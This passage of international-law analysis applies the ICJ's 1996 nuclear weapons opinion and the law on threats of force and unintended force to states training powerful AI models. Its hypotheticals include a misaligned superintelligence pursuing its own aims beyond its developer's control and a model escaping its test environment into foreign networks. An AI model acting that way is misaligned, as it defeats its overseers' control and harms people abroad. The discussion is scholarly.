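In paragraph 39, the Court held that the Charter's rules on force are the same for every weapon, and that they neither ban nor permit any specific weapon, including nuclear weapons. A government whose weapon is a new kind of computer program is therefore still bound by the ban on force, and its rivals do not gain a wider right of self-defence because the program is new and frightening.

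Paragraph 47 deals with states that announce in advance when they would use force. The Court said that declaring a readiness to use force is an unlawful threat if using that force would be unlawful for any reason. Its examples were threatening force to take another state's territory, or to make that state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". A state that promises to defend itself if invaded does not make an unlawful threat, as long as the planned defence would be lawful.

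In paragraph 48, the Court accepted that possessing nuclear weapons may justify "an inference of preparedness to use them". Deterrence discourages an attack by showing that it would achieve nothing, and it works only if other states believe that the owner would use the weapons. But the Court did not treat preparedness alone as an unlawful threat. It said that the answer depends on the particular use the owner envisages. The threat is unlawful if that use would be directed against another state's territory or political independence, or against the purposes of the United Nations. It is also unlawful if the use, though meant as defence, would inevitably be unnecessary or disproportionate.

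Two states with identical arsenals may therefore be in different legal positions. If one keeps its missiles to repel an invasion and the other keeps them to force its neighbour to give up a province, only the second is clearly making an unlawful threat.

### A vote of seven to seven

The Court decided by thirteen votes to one to answer the Assembly's question, and then made six findings in paragraph 105.

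| Finding | Vote |
|---|---|
| No treaty or customary rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| No treaty or customary rule prohibits it comprehensively and universally | 11 to 3 |
| A threat or use of force with nuclear weapons is unlawful if it is contrary to Article 2(4) and fails to meet all the requirements of Article 51 | Unanimous |
| Any threat or use should also comply with the law of armed conflict and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
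| The threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, with a state's survival at stake | 7 to 7, carried by the president's casting vote |
| States must negotiate in good faith towards complete nuclear disarmament, and conclude those negotiations | Unanimous |

Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly to the Court's second finding, that no universal ban existed. The treaty came into force in 2021, but it binds only the states that join it, and no nuclear power has joined.

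The judges split evenly on the fifth finding. The law of armed conflict requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid causing unnecessary suffering, and the Court thought the use of nuclear weapons could hardly meet those requirements. But in paragraph 96 it said that it also had to consider every state's "fundamental right" to survival and the policy of deterrence that many states had followed for years. In paragraph 97 it concluded that it could not say definitively whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons in an extreme circumstance of self-defence.

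The formal finding is worded slightly more broadly than paragraph 97. Paragraph 97 concerns a state's use of nuclear weapons when "its very survival" is at stake. The finding also covers threats to use them, and refers to the survival of "a State", which could include an ally that the nuclear power is defending. The Court did not explain the change.

The seven judges who voted against the fifth finding did so for very different reasons. Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons unlawful in all circumstances and objected to the word "generally" in the finding. Koroma called the uncertainty about extreme self-defence unsustainable under existing law (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, 1996). Schwebel, by contrast, argued that some uses could be lawful, such as a nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles (*Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel*, 1996). He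 found it "astounding" that the Court had no answer to the most important question of the age about the use of force. Higgins read the Court's analysis as showing that nothing in the Charter, custom or treaties makes the threat or use of nuclear weapons unlawful in itself (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*).

### The judges on deterrence

The Court said that it did not intend to pronounce on the policy of deterrence. Several judges did so in their own opinions.

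Schwebel thought that deterrence always contains a threat, since otherwise it "would not deter". The nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch at all times, and sometimes publish their plans for using them. Schwebel considered such threats lawful in some circumstances. He relied on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he read as recognising that five states may legitimately possess nuclear weapons until disarmament is achieved. He reasoned that if their possession is lawful, and if possession makes up most of deterrence and deterrence makes up most of a threat, then the practice of states cannot rule out every nuclear threat.

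Weeramantry agreed that deterrence is a threat but concluded that this makes it unlawful. He distinguished it from possession, seeing "a vast difference" between weapons in a warehouse and weapons fitted to missiles, with crews on duty day and night. He reasoned that a secret intention to do wrong has no legal consequences until the person acts on it, but that announcing it, even by implication, turns it into a threat. Deterrence must be communicated, because it works only if the other side knows about it. He also read the Non-Proliferation Treaty more narrowly than Schwebel did, as at most a temporary acceptance that five states had these weapons.

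Judge Shi voted for all the findings, but in *Declaration of Judge Shi* (1996) he objected to the weight the Court gave to deterrence. He regarded deterrence as a policy of certain powerful states and argued that the law should regulate it instead of adapting to it.

Schwebel and Weeramantry disagreed about the law, but both identified a threat by looking for visible readiness to use the weapons. A model halfway through training is further from being ready for use than a warhead in storage, because the warhead already works.

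### Threats, survival and Article 51

The opinion does not give states a right to attack a country for possessing nuclear weapons. The Court considered possession under Article 2(4), as a possible threat of force. It discussed Article 51 as a limit on how a state may use nuclear weapons in its own defence, and did not consider whether one state's arsenal entitles another to strike first. Even if the Court had held that possession is an unlawful threat, another state could have used force in self-defence only against an armed attack or, on many readings, an imminent one. If possession alone were enough, any nuclear power could lawfully have attacked another at any time during the Cold War.

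A Security Council resolution of April 1995, which both the Court and Schwebel quoted, treated threats and attacks separately. Under it, if anyone threatened a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty with nuclear aggression, any state could bring the matter to the Council so that the Council could arrange help. In a separate paragraph, the Council reaffirmed the right of self-defence, but only "if an armed attack occurs".

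The Court's fifth finding concerns a state that is already entitled to defend itself. The Court was unsure whether such a state could use a nuclear weapon when its survival was at stake. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might argue that if the Court would not condemn even nuclear weapons in that situation, a state whose survival is at stake may surely bomb a data centre. But paragraph 96 ties the right of survival to self-defence "in accordance with Article 51", and the judges unanimously required any threat or use of nuclear weapons to meet that article's conditions. A danger to survival may affect how much force is proportionate once the right of self-defence exists, but the opinion does not treat that danger as a substitute for an armed attack.

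Schwebel feared that the Court's language would encourage the opposite reading, that states' supreme interests override the Charter. In his dissent, he quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who thought it contradictory to claim self-defence as a legal right while denying that the law can judge it. The same objection would apply to a state that bombed a data centre in the name of survival but refused to identify the attack it was answering.

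### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Court wrote that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons in space or time, and that these weapons could destroy all civilisation. Much the same might be true of a misaligned superintelligence. The Court said it had to take these characteristics into account, but it still applied the ordinary rules on force and the conduct of war. It did not treat the weapons' destructiveness as a reason to lower the threshold for a threat. A finished warhead has hardly any purpose except destruction, so if possessing one is not in itself an unlawful threat, it is difficult to see why training a model would be.

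Some states also argued that nuclear war was so likely to escalate that no nuclear response could ever be proportionate. The Court declined to estimate the risk and said only that states should bear it in mind when judging proportionality. People who think an AI project has a substantial chance of ending in catastrophe make a similar argument, but the opinion offers little support for the idea that a high enough risk is itself a threat of force.

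The comparison with nuclear weapons is much weaker when nobody can control the model. In paragraph 48, the Court reasons from what a state possesses to what it is prepared to do. That makes sense for missiles, because they launch when their owner orders it, and the owner can promise not to fire unless attacked. The developer of a misaligned superintelligence could not reliably make such a promise or carry out a threat, because the system would pursue its own aims. The danger would no longer depend on what any government intended. This makes the model more frightening than a nuclear arsenal in one respect, but harder to describe as a threat of force, because no state is signalling that it will use force.

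A government might try to exploit its lack of control over a dangerous model by warning that it will respond to any attack by releasing it. That would be a threat in the Court's sense, since the government has announced what it would do. The threat would probably be unlawful, because self-defence permits only necessary and proportionate force, and a government that cannot direct the model cannot keep the harm within those limits.

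Another difference is that AI models have many civilian uses. If a state has a nuclear warhead, other states can reasonably infer that it is prepared to use it as a weapon. They can infer much less from a general-purpose model, which may be meant for writing software or designing drugs. A better nuclear comparison might be a reactor or a uranium enrichment plant. As Schwebel recounts, the Non-Proliferation Treaty preserves every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections to check that they do not divert it to weapons. Other states could infer more if a defence ministry trained the model on the layout of a rival's military networks, but the evidence of hostile plans would then come mostly from the choice of training material, not from the model's general ability.

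The Court was also considering weapons that already existed. It mentioned manufacture and testing mainly when listing treaties that restrict them, and found that those treaties might foreshadow a general ban on use but did not amount to one. States that have not joined such a treaty are largely free to arm. France cited a passage in *Nicaragua*, which Weeramantry quotes, holding that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. A state that is still building something is further from using it than a state that has finished, so there should be even less reason to infer that it is prepared to use it.

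Training can involve possession as well as building. Developers regularly save copies of a model during a run, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the final version, so a state could possess a usable model while training continued. The reasoning about possession would then apply to the saved copy, and other states would still have to show what unlawful use its owner envisaged.

Schwebel thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised the right of five states to have nuclear weapons. No treaty recognises a right to have a dangerous AI model, so AI developers can't make the same argument, but they may not need it. The Court found that states do not need specific permission to use a weapon, and that its use is unlawful only if a rule prohibits it. The law is therefore unlikely to require permission to train a model.

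### Applying the opinion to the dominance and accident cases

In the dominance case, a state says it will use its model to overpower its rivals. If it means it will crash their aircraft or disable their defences unless they submit, it has declared a readiness to use unlawful force, and paragraph 47 covers that almost exactly. It has not threatened force if it means only that its companies will outcompete everyone else's. The Court did not say whether a state can threaten others with a weapon it has not finished.

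Under the Court's reasoning, the announcement and the use it describes would make the threat unlawful, and the training would mainly help show that the state was serious. If the state had instead said it would use the same model only to disable missiles fired at its own cities, that use could be necessary and proportionate, so the training would not be an unlawful threat. If the state said nothing, its rivals would have to infer its plans from other evidence. Even a proven threat would not by itself entitle them to bomb the data centre.

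The Court's test also applies to rivals' threats under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, at least where the threatened sabotage would amount to force. A warning to "stop training or we will destroy your data centre" closely resembles the Court's example of using a threat of force to make a state abandon a political or economic path, and it is unlawful unless the strike itself would be lawful.

Schwebel describes a conditional threat that was easier to defend. In January 1991, shortly before a coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, not to use chemical or biological weapons. Baker deliberately left the impression that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons, although the president had already decided against using them. Aziz later told a UN weapons inspector, Rolf Ekeus, that the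 warning had been decisive, but Ekeus advised treating this claim with caution. Schwebel thought the threat plainly lawful. Iraq had already invaded Kuwait, the Security Council had authorised force, and Baker was warning against the use of prohibited weapons. None of these justifications applies to a threat to bomb a data centre over a training run that breaks no rule.

The accident case does not fit the Court's test for a threat. The test in paragraph 48 depends on the particular use of force that a state envisages. Here, a company is training a model for profit and envisages no use of force, and its government has not signalled any intention to use force either. The possibility that the model could devastate every country does not show such an intention, just as the power of a warhead did not settle whether possessing nuclear weapons was a threat.

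A less famous passage of the opinion, on the environmental effects of nuclear weapons, is closer to the accident case. In it, the Court recognised that states have a general duty to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control respect the environment of other countries. A government can breach that duty without threatening anyone. But the duty as the Court expressed it protects the environment, and a runaway model might do most of its damage to computer networks and the people who depend on them.

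## When does building up a capability become a threat of force?

The 1996 opinion explains when a threat of force is unlawful but does not define a threat. This matters because a government that trains a powerful AI model may never say what the model is for. Its rivals would then have to argue that the training itself was the threat, and they would have little law to rely on. *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force* (Smith, 2018) finds that legal writers have neglected threats compared with actual force. *Threatening Force in Cyberspace* (Hollis and van Benthem, 2021) makes the point that governments have neglected them too.

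### Competing definitions

In a widely cited 1963 definition, the British international lawyer Ian Brownlie described a threat of force as a government's express or implied promise to use force if another state does not accept its demands. An ultimatum is the obvious example. Under this definition, a state that arms itself without making demands is not threatening force, even if its neighbours are alarmed.

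Later writers put more weight on conduct. Romana Sadurska argued in 1988 that a threat is an act of coercion, meant to narrow its target's choices by making the target apprehensive. A fleet anchored off a port can do that without any announcement. Nikolas Stürchler's 2007 book on threats also covers militarisation and shows of force, but he thought nobody would expect force without "a peg of dispute" to hang the expectation on. In an article the same year, Roscini accepted that either words or actions can convey a threat, provided that the state making it decides whether to carry it out.

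Sadurska also thought that a threat might sometimes be acceptable where force would not be, because a threat can settle a crisis without bloodshed. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction might welcome that argument, because they hope that threatening sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. But the argument is incompatible with the 1996 opinion, under which a threat is unlawful whenever the threatened force would be.

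The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN, spent years trying to define a threat of aggression. Its 1991 draft covered declarations, shows of force and "any other measures" that would give a government good reason to believe that another state was seriously contemplating aggression against it. The Commission meant the test to be objective, so an impartial third party had to be able to verify the grounds for the fear. In 1995 it set the provision aside as too vague, and no official definition has replaced it. Even the broad 1991 wording would not cover most training runs, because a huge data centre gives other governments good reason to believe that a state wants a powerful model, but not that it is contemplating an attack on them.

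### Armaments, exercises and troop movements

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, Nicaragua complained to the International Court of Justice that the United States had tried to intimidate it by holding large military exercises with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border. The Court was not satisfied that the exercises, in the circumstances, breached the ban on threats of force, and it gave little explanation.

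The United States alleged that Nicaragua was so heavily armed that it must have aggressive plans. The Court refused to examine this allegation, because international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. This makes it hard to treat a training run as a threat because of its size alone. A state that has not agreed to any limits may build as many tanks as it likes, and presumably as large a data centre. A court could still consider a build-up alongside other evidence of a threat.

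The *Corfu Channel* case shows how much the surrounding events matter. Albania fired on British ships near its coast in May 1946. Five months later, British warships passed close to that coast with their crews at action stations. The Court held that, in these circumstances, the show of force did not violate Albania's sovereignty, although states have since been less tolerant of such displays.

The Security Council took a much stricter view of Iraq in October 1994, when Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait, which it had invaded four years earlier. Although the troops were still on Iraqi soil, the Council condemned the deployment in Resolution 949 and demanded that Iraq withdraw them. It also ordered Iraq not to strengthen its forces in the south or use its forces again "in a hostile or provocative manner" to threaten its neighbours. The resolution shows that states can recognise a threat in movements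 within a country's own borders, at least when that country has invaded the neighbour concerned before. It does not prove that the troop movement alone breached Article 2(4), because the Council was using its powers to keep the peace.

States disagreed more when Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021. Russia denied that it planned to invade and told the Security Council that it had the right to position forces as it wished on its own territory. China supported that view. Russia invaded in February 2022. *The threat of Russia's force in Ukraine* (Jankovic and Roeben, 2024) examines the episode as a threat of force. A government training a model could make the same kind of denial, and it would be harder to disprove, because satellites can photograph tanks near a border but cannot show what a model is for.

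An arbitral tribunal found an unlawful threat in a much smaller incident. In June 2000, CGX, an oil company licensed by Guyana, was about to drill in waters that Suriname also claimed. International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname Arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* recounts that Suriname's navy ordered the company's vessels to leave within 12 hours, or "the consequences will be yours". The vessels left, and Suriname later described the order as law enforcement. In *Guyana/Suriname* (2007), the tribunal held that it was a threat of force in breach of the UN Charter and the law of the sea, although the navy had not fired a shot or said what the consequences would be.

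Suriname's few words to a drilling crew were an unlawful threat, while military exercises by the far more powerful United States were not. Whether a capability becomes a threat therefore depends less on its size than on what the state conveys about using it.

### Code hidden in another state's networks

The closest modern parallel to a capability not yet used is "pre-positioning", which *Cyber-rattling* (Skingsley, 2024) defines as installing code on a rival state's network to allow hostile activity later if required. Well-known examples are the intrusions by Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that American agencies link to the Chinese government. War on the Rocks distinguishes these intrusions, which prepare for a conflict, from those of Salt Typhoon, a large espionage operation.

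Hollis and van Benthem (2021), in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations*, argue that lawyers should consider whether intrusions like the SolarWinds operation of 2020 threaten force. In that operation, hackers hid a "backdoor" in widely used software that let them copy data, disable services and restart machines. Public reports suggested that they only stole data from a limited group of victims, and nothing indicated that force would follow. But the same kind of access to a nuclear power station or water plant might allow an intruder to kill people.

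Hollis and van Benthem think that intrusions deserve this scrutiny more often than conventional military preparations do. An intruder has already deployed a capability inside the victim's systems, while a state that moves warships outside another's borders has only displayed one. The victim also cannot easily tell spying from sabotage, because both begin with the same access.

Secrecy is a problem for this argument. *Resorting to the Use of Force in Nuclear Operations* (Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, 2021) follows the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, in holding that a threat must communicate something, explicitly or by implication. An intruder who hopes nobody will find the code is not obviously communicating anything. Hollis and van Benthem reply that an intention to use force can be judged from objective signs. Such signs help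 to prove what the intruder intends, but they do not fully explain how hidden code communicates anything before someone finds it.

Governments have not settled the question. Canada stated in 2022 that the ban on threats applies in cyberspace, according to CCDCOE's *Use of force*. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* still advises governments to work out which cyber operations would violate that ban. Hollis has since become more pessimistic about existing law. In *New Challenges and New Concepts*, he and Sukumar conclude that current rules, including the ban on threats, are badly suited to pre-positioning. They propose a new rule to protect civilian infrastructure whose loss would foreseeably kill people.

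A model in training is less likely to count as a threat than an implant, because it is unfinished, not aimed at anyone and still in its developer's building. The spill-over case is closer to a threat. If a model escaped its test environment and entered a foreign water company's network, the company would see something very like an implant. There would still be no threat if nobody had sent the model, but that might change if the developer's government found out and deliberately left it there during a dispute.

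### What turns capability into threat?

A demand is the clearest sign of a threat, and Brownlie's definition requires one. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg disagree, arguing that a state makes an unlawful threat if it announces that it will launch a nuclear weapon at another, even if it asks for nothing. This seems right, since an attack is no less menacing when the victim cannot avoid it by giving in. But a demand is still valuable evidence, because it shows what a build-up is for.

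A threat must also be directed at a particular state. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg hold that merely acquiring nuclear weapons, or keeping them to deter attackers in general, is therefore not a threat. Some governments still treat possession itself as a threat, as they did in 1996, but this minority view currently lacks the general support that a customary rule requires. If it prevailed, a state might be threatening all others just by having a model that could overpower any of them.

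Credibility matters because nobody changes course over a threat they do not believe. An EU-backed inquiry into the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, which Hollis and van Benthem quote, considered it enough that a state created "a calculated expectation" that a challenge might be met with military force. Experts disagree about whether a leader can make an unlawful threat with a weapon the state clearly does not have. This disagreement matters for AI because a model in training is a weapon that does not exist yet and may never work.

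Context often decides whether a silent build-up is a threat. The Georgia inquiry listed signs of hostile intent in a show of force: it is "non-routine, suspiciously timed, scaled up, intensified", close to the other state, arranged as if for a real clash, and easy to connect to a foreign-policy message. The inquiry considered surveillance flights, repeated exchanges of fire and the purchase of modern weapons together. Some of these signs carry over to AI. For example, a defence ministry might suddenly take over a commercial data centre during a border crisis, train a model on the rival's air-defence software, and rehearse an attack on a replica. Distance matters little for software, and scale is a weaker sign of hostile intent than it is for troops, because companies routinely enlarge their training runs.

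### Changing what the state says

Small changes to what the state says or does in the dominance case can change the legal answer.

| What the state says or does during training | Is it a threat of force? |
|---|---|
| It tells a neighbour that it will use the model to destroy the neighbour's air force unless it receives a disputed province | Yes, if the neighbour has good reason to take it seriously |
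| It says it will destroy the neighbour's air force, but makes no demand | Yes for Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, but not on Brownlie's definition |
| It says it will "overpower its rivals", without saying who they are or how | Uncertain |
| It says its companies will drive foreign competitors out of business | No, because economic pressure is not force |
| It says nothing, but a crisis is under way and it trains the model to attack the neighbour's defences | Possibly, if the neighbour can show this with objective evidence |
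| It says nothing and trains a general-purpose model | No |

The vague boast is the hardest to classify. If the state has one obvious rival and the two are already in dispute, everyone will know who it means. In 1962, Pakistan complained to the Security Council about an Indian pamphlet on Kashmir, which said that there was "a limit to patience and tolerance". Pakistan considered this a threat of force, though the words described no military action. Under the Commission's objective test, Pakistan's alarm was not enough by itself to establish a threat, and a rival government's alarm about a speech on AI would not be enough either.

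A government that makes a specific demand can be threatening force even if its model is unfinished. If it says that the model will be ready in March and that a neighbour must surrender a province before then, the neighbour faces pressure now. The case for calling this a threat of force is weaker if completion is years away or depends on a scientific breakthrough, because a remote danger affects present decisions less. Stürchler treated imminence as a quality of threats for this kind of reason, but a threat can put immediate pressure on a government long before the attack is imminent.

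Even a successful complaint might not stop the training. A state that has made an unlawful threat must end that threat. Iraq had to withdraw its troops because their position was the threat, but a government that made its threat in a speech could retract the speech and carry on training. It would have to stop training only if the training itself conveyed the threat.

The rules also offer little protection against a government that keeps its plans secret, although a secret plan may be more dangerous than an announced one because the neighbouring state has no chance to prepare or negotiate.

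### Why the accident case is not a threat

In the accident case, the company makes no demand of any foreign government and has no particular victim in mind. Roscini's definition also requires that a threatening state be able to decide whether to carry out the threat, but the company fears losing that control. A warning from its engineers that the model might escape would frighten other countries, but it would not be a promise to use force. Article 2(4) binds states, so the company's statements would matter only if they counted as a state's.

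A government could make the accident case coercive by refusing to halt the company's risky training run unless other countries lifted their trade sanctions. It would then be making a demand of particular countries, and they might well believe it would follow through. But it would be promising to tolerate a danger, not to attack anyone, so "threat of force" would be a strained description. The demand might instead be unlawful intervention, and the refusal might breach the state's duty to prevent harm abroad. If the government said it would send the model into foreign networks, it would be threatening force in the ordinary sense.

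### What may a threatened state do?

An unlawful threat does not by itself give the threatened state a right to use force, because Article 51 requires an armed attack. In *Nicaragua*, the Court recognised only proportionate countermeasures as a response to force below that level, and a threat not yet carried out can hardly justify more. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg also reject self-defence against such lesser force.

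*Prohibiting Threats of Aggression* (Swaine, 2025) observes that the law distinguishes more and less serious uses of force but makes no such distinction among threats, so even an especially grave threat does not give rise to self-defence in the way an armed attack does. A threat may help to prove that an attack is imminent, but any right to use force would then come from the approaching attack. If someone threatens to use a model that is still months from completion, the threat is evidence of hostility, but the months remaining are evidence that there is time to try something other than force.

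The threatened state can publicise the threat, demand that it stop, and take the matter to the Security Council. It can also take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as ending chip sales or suspending a joint project. Germany, for example, halted the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline from Russia in February 2022, two days before the invasion of Ukraine. The state can go further and take countermeasures, suspending obligations it owes to the threatening state, but the *Guyana/Suriname* tribunal confirmed that countermeasures may not involve force, which rules out bombing the data centre.

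A court or tribunal with jurisdiction can declare the threat unlawful. Guyana won such a ruling but no compensation, because the tribunal thought its decision on the maritime boundary sufficiently addressed the injury.

Meanwhile, the threatened state may strengthen its defences, disconnect vulnerable systems and seek allies. It may also warn that it will fight back if attacked, but it may not threaten an unlawful strike on the data centre. Similarly, Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg write that a state can breach Article 2(4) by threatening to destroy a facility holding another state's nuclear weapons, even if it attaches no demand to the threat.

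If the threatened state gives in, the agreement it signs may have no legal force. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. A neighbour that signed away its province because it feared an AI attack could therefore still claim the province in law. Governments have seldom invoked this rule. Yugoslavia accepted the 1999 Kumanovo Agreement, which ended the Kosovo war, under the threat of further NATO bombing, and the agreement's validity was never examined on that ground.

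## Does an armed attack require hostile intent?

Unlike a threat, a use of force may not require intent, because a missile fired by mistake does as much damage as one fired on purpose. If an accident can be an armed attack, a country whose model did serious harm abroad could face a lawful military response even if it proved that the harm was unintended.

Unintended force raises two separate legal questions: whether it breaches Article 2(4), so that the state that used it owes reparation, and whether it can be an armed attack, which would entitle the victim to use force in self-defence. A government might therefore owe reparation for an accident without the victim having a right to respond with force.

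### Specific, hostile and general intent

Lawyers who say that Article 2(4) requires intent can mean different things by it, and Buchan separates three versions.

"Specific intent" is the aim of hitting a particular target in another state. If the rule requires specific intent, a state does not breach it when its pilot aims at a barracks and hits a nearby school instead. That is hard to accept, because the state still intended to bomb the other country and did so.

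"Hostile intent" is the aim of using force against a particular state. If hostile intent is required, bombing a school in the target state is a breach, but a bomb that strays into a neighbouring country is not, because the attacker did not intend to use force there. A state that means only to spy on another's computers but accidentally wipes critical data also lacks hostile intent.

"General intent" means intending to use force, whoever the target is. A state with this intent is responsible for the force wherever it lands, including in a country its commanders never considered. If general intent is enough, the rule excuses only accidents in which nobody meant to use force, such as a technical fault that launches a missile.

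Buchan thinks Article 2(4) requires none of these. On this view, responsibility is "objective", meaning that a state is responsible for the force it causes whether or not it was at fault.

| What happens | If specific intent is required | If hostile intent is required | If general intent is required | If no intent is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state aims at a barracks in a rival state and hits a school there | No breach | Breach | Breach | Breach |
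| The bomb strays and hits a third state | No breach | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| A spying program accidentally cripples a rival's computer networks | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |
| A technical fault launches a missile that hits another state | No breach | No breach | No breach | Breach |

A model that breaks out of a test and damages foreign networks most resembles the spying program or the faulty missile. Whether such an incident puts a state in breach of Article 2(4) depends on whether the rule requires any intent.

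Buchan notes that a state can have hostile intent without wanting the harm, if it is virtually certain that its operation will have forcible effects in the ordinary course of events. So a government that knew its next test would almost certainly crash a neighbour's power grid could not deny hostile intent by saying it wanted only the test results.

### The case for requiring intent

According to Buchan, most scholars who have considered the question think Article 2(4) requires hostile intent. Buchan quotes Olivier Corten, who argues that a state "resorts to force" against another only if it wants to make the other do something or refrain from doing something. The text of Article 2(4) does not mention intent, so supporters of this view also draw on related rules and on what states have done.

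Erin Pobjie looks to the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a 1928 treaty whose parties renounced war as "an instrument of national policy". Using something as an instrument of policy is a deliberate act, and Pobjie regards the Charter's ban on force as in many ways a continuation of the Pact's ban on war. Buchan objects that Article 2(4) is clearly wider, because it forbids force and not only war, so the limits of the older treaty need not carry over. Buchan is right that the Pact does not show that Article 2(4) covers only deliberate acts, though the article might still be limited in that way.

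Christian Henderson argues from the rule against intervention, which forbids one state to coerce another over matters the other is entitled to decide. Henderson considers "unintentional coercion" something of a misnomer and treats force as a specific form of intervention, so if intervention requires intent, force must too. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in *Nicaragua*, where it called coercion "particularly obvious" in an intervention that uses force. Buchan, however, thinks the two rules have diverged, so that the rule against intervention now concerns coercion while the rule against force concerns violence, which often coerces its victim but does not have to. Even Pobjie finds it unclear from *Nicaragua* whether force must always be coercive.

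Another argument for requiring intent is based on threats of force, which Article 2(4) forbids in the same sentence as the use of force. A threat is unlawful only if the threatened force would be. Pobjie suggests that if a threat requires an intention to coerce, so does the use of force. Buchan replies that the two can have different conditions even though they share a sentence. They should, because a threat requires an intention in order to convey what a state is prepared to do, while a bomb can do damage even where nobody meant it to fall.

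### Belgrade and the *Vincennes*

Both sides also appeal to state practice, mainly the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircrew relying on an outdated map hit the embassy, killing several Chinese citizens and injuring many others. China told the Security Council that the bombing grossly violated its sovereignty and the conventions on diplomatic relations, but it did not specifically allege a breach of the ban on force. Henderson and others infer that China saw no such breach, because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia, not China.

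Buchan reads the same debate differently. China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and that the bombing, "whether deliberate or not", had broken international law. Russia and Iraq called it a violation of the UN Charter. Buchan concedes that none of them named the ban on force, but thinks they had it in mind.

If so, they might have thought general intent was enough, since the United States had certainly meant to bomb someone. They might also have blamed it for negligence, because the CIA had reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing that the embassy had moved in 1996. Because they condemned the bombing without discussing whether it was deliberate or careless, Buchan prefers a third explanation, that they considered fault irrelevant.

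There is too little evidence to support either side with much confidence. China's complaint makes sense under the rules it cited, on sovereignty and the protection of embassies, without relying on Article 2(4). Russia already considered NATO's whole campaign a violation of the Charter, so its remark may have had little to do with the law on mistakes.

In the other incident, on 3 July 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an Iranian fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Iran sued the United States at the International Court, arguing mainly that the ship had shot down a civilian aircraft intentionally. It added that even a mistaken identification would have involved "gross negligence and recklessness" and would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful". Buchan takes this to suggest that negligence is enough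 for a breach of Article 2(4). The two governments settled in 1996, before the Court ruled.

The incident does not count against the view that an armed attack requires hostile intent. The ship fired deliberately at an aircraft that its crew believed to be Iranian and military, so the United States did mean to use force against Iran. The crew were mistaken about whether they were under attack. The case is therefore better evidence on mistaken self-defence than on accidental force. A closer parallel in AI than an escaped model would be a government that bombs a data centre because it wrongly believes that the model inside is about to attack. That government would plainly intend to use force, and its only defence would be that the law excuses its mistake.

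Nigeria raised a similar issue after Cameroon accused it of using force in the Bakassi Peninsula, which both countries claimed. It argued that even if the land belonged to Cameroon, Nigerian troops were there because of an "honest belief" or a "reasonable mistake". In 2002 the Court ruled that the peninsula was Cameroon's, but it did not decide whether Nigeria had breached Article 2(4).

### Governments on cyber operations

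Governments' official statements on cyber operations give Buchan better support. None so far requires intention or negligence for a breach. Australia and New Zealand would count the effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union would count those the state expected. The United States lists intent as one factor among several, such as the target and the effects. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, sees the same trend and expects AI to strengthen it, because AI systems can be so opaque that nobody could reconstruct what was intended.

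The statements assume that a state has chosen to carry out an operation. Marques gives the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that reportedly targeted particular industrial control systems but spread much further. A state that releases such a program cannot deny responsibility for the wider damage merely because it hoped for less. It is much less clear that the statements cover a state that carried out no operation against anyone, such as one whose research laboratory lost control of a model during a routine test.

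Buchan also worries that requiring intent would excuse unintended harm. A program meant only to guard a state's own networks might malfunction and attack another country's. The operator of a failing drone might drop its weapons over mountains that looked empty and hit a village. The victims would need the rule's protection as much as anyone else, and they would struggle to prove what a state had intended. Ian Brownlie, who wrote the 1963 definition of a threat, called a state's aggressive intent "something of a chimera".

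These are strong reasons for holding a state responsible when it deliberately uses force and hits the wrong country. They also favour responsibility for pure accidents, but state practice gives weaker support for that and most scholars still disagree. Existing law probably does not require a state to have meant to hurt the particular country it hit, but it is unsettled whether the state must have meant to use force at all.

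### A tanker, some mines and missing motives

The test for an armed attack should arguably be stricter than the test for a breach of Article 2(4), because the victim of an armed attack may respond with force. A country harmed by an accident usually needs an apology, repairs and a promise of better safeguards, none of which requires the use of force. The International Court of Justice has twice treated a state's purpose as relevant to whether an armed attack took place.

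In *Nicaragua*, the Court found Nicaragua responsible for incursions into Honduras and Costa Rica between 1982 and 1984. It said it was difficult to decide whether these were armed attacks because it had very little information about their circumstances or "possible motivations". It did not explain which motives would have mattered. Soldiers who had chased rebels over the border, for example, might have had no hostile intent towards Honduras. Marques reads the judgment as making the intentions behind an operation irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with the Court's interest in motives.

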